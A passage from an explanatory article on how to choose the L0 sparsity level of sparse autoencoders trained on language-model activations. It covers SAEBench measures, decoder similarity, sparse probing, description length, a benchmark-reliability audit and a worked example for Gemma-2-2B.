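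They scored each autoencoder on eight measures. The table leaves out unlearning, which tests whether editing latents can remove the model's knowledge of biology. Gemma-2-2B answered well enough for a proper test on only one of the available question sets.

| Measure | What it tests | Trend as L0 rises |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and use the description to predict where it fires | Often gets worse |
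| Loss recovered | Whether the reconstruction preserves next-token prediction | Improves |
| Absorption | Whether general latents stay silent where they should fire | Improves |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact about an entity and leave others alone | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Improves, with the best scores above 400 |
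| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |

RAVEL shows why an L0 that suits reading latents may not suit editing them. In one example, the researcher tries to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language as French. The test copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If one latent represents both country and language, the edit changes both.

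Karvonen and colleagues were surprised that TPP scores were best at L0s above 400, although this result fits the idea that strong sparsity mixes concepts. SCR, a closely related metric, did not show the same pattern.

They describe an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance, but warn against combining the measures into a single score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The range is therefore a judgement about conflicting goals, not an estimate of how many features the model has active. An autoencoder whose correct L0 is 200 could still be easier to read at 100.

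### Choosing L0 by decoder similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a measure that needs no labelled concepts. If many latents contain part of the same correlated feature, their decoder directions should resemble one another. The average similarity over all pairs of latents is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\frac{d_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}\right|$$

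The absolute value makes negative overlaps count as well as positive ones. To choose an L0, a researcher would:

1. Train autoencoders of the same kind and width at a range of L0s.
2. Calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each one.
3. Plot the values and follow the curve from high L0 towards low L0.
4. Choose an L0 near the elbow, just before the similarity starts to rise sharply.

In the toy model with 50 features, the similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the features had to share 40 dimensions and so overlapped. With only 25 latents, it was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which was also where those latents were purest.

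They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 500 million tokens per autoencoder and three runs at each L0. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was almost flat over a wide range above the elbow, with its minimum somewhere in that range.

On a later Gemma layer, the minimum was at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. The JumpReLU curve also rose much less at high L0, so overestimating L0 may do less harm with JumpReLU.

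The measure easily detects mixing that adds a large component of the same feature to every latent, but it is much less sensitive when the component is small or few latents contain it. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If mixing adds the same extra feature to every latent, with a component of size $\gamma$, each pair's similarity shifts by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma$ = 0.3, the average rises to 0.09. With $\gamma$ = 0.1, it rises by only about 11%. If just a tenth of the latents contain the feature, with $\gamma$ = 0.3, only 1% of pairs are affected and the average rises by about 4%.

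Decoder similarity detects widespread, strong mixing well but is poor at detecting mixing within a small group of latents. It also counts every overlap as a fault, even though related features may overlap in the language model itself and absorption makes decoder directions overlap for a reason other than mixing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts to test.

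They also tried to find the minimum during a single training run. Every 100 steps, their program estimated how the similarity had responded to the last change in L0, then adjusted L0 again. A small bias pushed L0 downward when the curve was flat. The program had to start from a high L0 to avoid lasting damage. It worked very well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones, where the similarity responds slowly and the program can easily overshoot the elbow.

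### Choosing L0 by sparse probing

When labelled concepts are available, sparse probing gives a more direct check. For each concept, a researcher collects texts with and without it and finds the latents whose average values differ most between the two groups. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to detect the concept from those latents alone. High accuracy with one latent means that the autoencoder has concentrated the concept in that latent.

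Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested classifiers on more than 100 tasks, giving each classifier 16 latents. In both language models, the classifiers' scores peaked near the elbow of the similarity curve. This agreement is the main evidence for an L0 of about 200 in these models.

The peak is only slightly above the other scores, however. On the later Gemma layer, the plotted F1 scores ran from roughly 0.78 to 0.84 over L0s from about 10 to 3,000. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse probing only weakly distinguished between methods, widths and sparsity levels. Moving from an L0 of 100 to 200 may therefore matter less for detecting concepts than the argument for a correct L0 suggests.

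The score also depends on how many latents the classifier uses. A concept split between ten latents can score well with 16 latents and badly with one, so the one-latent score is more relevant to a researcher who plans to read latents individually.

### Choosing by description length

Another approach treats an autoencoder as a way of compressing activations. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey imagine sending a model's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits the latent values and a decoder that turns them back into approximate activations. The description length is the total number of bits, and the best autoencoder is the one with the shortest description whose error stays below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$:

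$$\mathrm{MDL}_\varepsilon(x) = \min \mathrm{DL}(\mathrm{SAE}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Loss}(x,\hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

The limit can apply to reconstruction error or to the change in next-token loss.

OpenAI's scaling formula provides an example. For GPT-4, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents and $k$ = 128 has about the same error as one with 2.4 million latents and $k$ = 32. Suppose each active latent's value takes eight bits:

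| Width | $k$ | Bits to identify the active latents | Bits for their values | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 128 | 1,460 | 1,024 | 2,484 |
| 2.4 million | 32 | 561 | 256 | 817 |

The wider, sparser autoencoder needs far fewer bits to describe each token, but its decoder is larger. If each decoder direction has 4,096 eight-bit numbers, the extra directions take about 74 billion bits. The shorter descriptions save that many bits after about 45 million tokens. Unlike a count of active latents, description length therefore accounts for width as well as activity.

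Choosing the autoencoder with the shortest description that meets an error limit is much less helpful when the width is already fixed. Raising L0 then lowers the error and lengthens the description, so the lowest L0 that meets the limit gives the shortest description. Choosing the limit therefore amounts to choosing the L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly object that the method can only compare autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction.

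Choosing the shortest description can also favor wrong features, because mixing and absorption both let an autoencoder reach a given error with fewer active latents. A code that uses the dependencies between features could remove the advantage of absorption. For example, if "short" is active, "starts with S" must be active too, so the sender needs no bits to encode the second feature.

### Letting the activation's length decide

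The number of active features varies between tokens, so some methods choose a separate number of latents for each one. Top-AFA, which Lee, Davies and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the length of the activation. If the active features have perpendicular directions of length one, Pythagoras's theorem gives

$$\lVert x\rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2$$

The autoencoder can add latents, starting with the strongest, until their combined length is close to that of the activation. Suppose the activation has length 5 and the largest latent values are 4, 2.5, 1.5, 0.7 and 0.1. The running totals of their squares are 16, 22.25, 24.5 and 24.99. Four latents bring the total close to 25, the square of the activation's length, so the fifth stays inactive.

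The rule depends on the features being nearly perpendicular. When red and green are both active with value 1 in the colour example, their directions partly cancel and the activation has length 1, so the rule would stop after one colour. If two features instead had an overlap of +0.5, the activation's squared length would be 3, while their squared values would add up to 2, so the rule would add another latent. Noise in the activation would have the same effect.

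According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Top-AFA tends to produce L0s much higher than researchers usually consider practical. Its loss also has an extra setting that may affect the result, so it doesn't fully remove the need to choose a sparsity level. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two other adaptive methods. AdaptiveK learns to estimate how complex each input is, while Group Bias Adaptation gives groups of latents different target firing frequencies.

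On artificial data with 128 features and a varying number active, Group Bias Adaptation recovered every feature when its target frequencies covered the full range, but only 3.9% when they were wrong. Ordinary TopK recovered 98.4% of the features at $k$ = 20 but 23.4% at $k$ = 50, so setting $k$ too high can greatly reduce recovery. Arguments for raising L0 focus on the opposite mistake, setting it too low.

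### How reliable the benchmark scores are

A sweep over L0 is useful only if the scores reflect real differences. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing called sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of five. To measure random variation in the tests themselves, he ran each one five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents. He then calculated how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be for a single test of each to show a reliable difference:

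| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference between scores is almost as large as the score itself. These limits cover only the randomness of the test, and training the same kind of autoencoder again can change the score further.

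Some scores are high even for an autoencoder with random weights. Chanin built one with about the same L0 as a trained autoencoder. In a reduced version of the tests, it scored 0.69 for automated interpretability and 0.74 for sparse probing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.79 and 0.86. A difference of 0.02 in interpretability is therefore a fifth of the gap between random and trained weights.

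Another test shuffled the decoder directions so that each latent had the wrong one. Interpretability and probing scores did not change, because they depend only on when latents fire, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Choosing L0 by probing alone therefore does not directly test the decoder directions, which matter for editing the model. Decoder similarity measures those directions but not when latents fire, so agreement between it and probing is better evidence than either alone.

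Chanin advises researchers to drop two disentanglement tests, SCR and TPP. This weakens two of SAEBench's findings about L0, that TPP scores are best at values above 400 and that SCR scores sometimes peak at moderate values. The finding that RAVEL scores are better at a high L0 is more reliable, although RAVEL's test data are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

The measures agreed more when the autoencoders were very different. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 on a set of four autoencoders made with two training methods at $k$ = 50 and 100, but only 0.08 on four similar Matryoshka autoencoders. A sweep should therefore use widely spaced L0s, since the scores may not distinguish 180 from 200. The audit did not test whether the measures identify the best L0 in a language model, because the best L0 there is unknown.

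### What happens when the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* allows a stricter check because the true features of its artificial activations are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on it, with 4,096 latents and L0s from 15 to 45.

One natural way to score the result is to pair each latent with a different true feature and average the similarity of their directions. Another is to give each latent an F1 score for firing exactly when its feature is present. According to the audit, the two scores favoured different L0s. F1 fell as L0 rose for four of the five kinds of autoencoder, and peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30 for Matryoshka autoencoders. The average similarity of directions rose gently or stayed level over the same range.

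Even when the features are fully known, the correct L0 depends on which property of the autoencoder matters most, because more active latents can help it learn good directions while making individual latents fire too often. The best F1 came at an L0 below the true value of 34. One likely reason is that 4,096 latents cannot represent all the features, and those they do represent account for fewer than 34 active features.

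The probing peak near 200 for language models is better evidence about the latents' directions than about whether each latent fires only when it should. The audit compared sparse probing with both true scores across the 35 trained autoencoders. With 16 latents per classifier and single features as targets, probing's rank correlation was 0.49 with the direction score and −0.22 with F1. For targets that combined two or three features, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. The classifier learns its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false firings that would mislead a person reading the list of active latents.

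TPP did badly here too. At its usual setting, its scores were almost uncorrelated with the match between directions, and their correlation with F1 was −0.69. An autoencoder built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones on SCR.

Artificial data cannot give the right L0 for a real model. The synthetic benchmark's features are all linear, and its designers had to guess how strongly real features overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. David Chanin worked on SAEBench, the decoder-similarity study, the synthetic benchmark and the audit, so these are not four independent lines of evidence.

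### Are public autoencoders too sparse?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0s listed for open autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most were below 100, while their own estimate of the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is 200 to 250. Newer collections, including *Gemma Scope 2* and *Qwen-Scope*, also mostly have L0s below that range.

If the estimate carries over to these models, many of their latents mix correlated features. But the estimate comes from a few layers of two small models, and the best L0 probably changes with the model, the layer and the width. Low L0 also has advantages for people who read latents one at a time. The evidence justifies checking important results at a higher L0, but it doesn't show that every autoencoder with an L0 below 100 is unusable.

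### A worked choice for Gemma-2-2B

Suppose a researcher wants an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. She plans to identify the latents involved in the model's answers and then edit them to test her explanation. She needs latents she can interpret, but their decoder directions must also be accurate.

The researcher first fixes the method and width, since the best L0 depends on both. BatchTopK with 32,768 latents is a convenient choice because she can set the average L0 directly and compare her results with published ones. She trains six autoencoders, with L0s of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, on the same 500 million tokens. Based on Chanin's training times, each should take about four or five hours on one Nvidia H100, or 24 to 30 hours in all.

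She then takes these measurements:

1. Decoder similarity, to find L0s with widespread mixing.
2. Sae-probes scores with one latent and with 16, to see whether known concepts have their own latents or are spread over several.
3. Automated interpretability and a manual look at random latents, including weak activations as well as the strongest.
4. Absorption, delta loss and RAVEL, because she intends to edit the model.

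She leaves out spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). If she has a particular concept in mind, she also labels a few hundred examples of it and checks which latents fire on them. That test deserves more weight than an average over unrelated concepts, since the best L0 for common concepts can be wrong for rare ones.

Based on the published curves, she would probably reject 25 and 50, where decoder similarity is likely to be clearly higher. At 800, she might see similarity rising again and probing scores falling, which would leave 100, 200 and 400.

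Suppose the autoencoder at an L0 of 200 scores 0.006 higher on one-latent probing than the one at 100, and 0.020 lower on automated interpretability. Both differences exceed the limits in the audit, so the two tests do rank these autoencoders in opposite orders. But with only one training run at each L0, she can't tell whether sparsity is the cause. She trains two more autoencoders at each L0, which takes another 16 to 20 hours, and checks whether the pattern holds.

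If it does, the choice depends on her purpose. She wants to edit latents, so a lower delta loss and a better RAVEL score at 200 would outweigh a small loss of interpretability. Someone who only wanted to browse the concepts in a text could reasonably choose 100. Only a large improvement in RAVEL or absorption would justify 400, because she would have to deal with twice as many latents per token, and BatchTopK's shared threshold may suit fewer latents at that level.

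If an L0 of 200 scores best, she could train another autoencoder at 150 or 250, but the scores may be too noisy to separate them. She would learn more by repeating the final experiment with the autoencoders she already has at 100 and 400. If editing the corresponding latents changes the model's answers in the same way at all three levels, her explanation doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right L0. If the effect appears only at 200, she should suspect that the latent mixes several features, and test the concept with a direction learned from labelled examples before relying on it.
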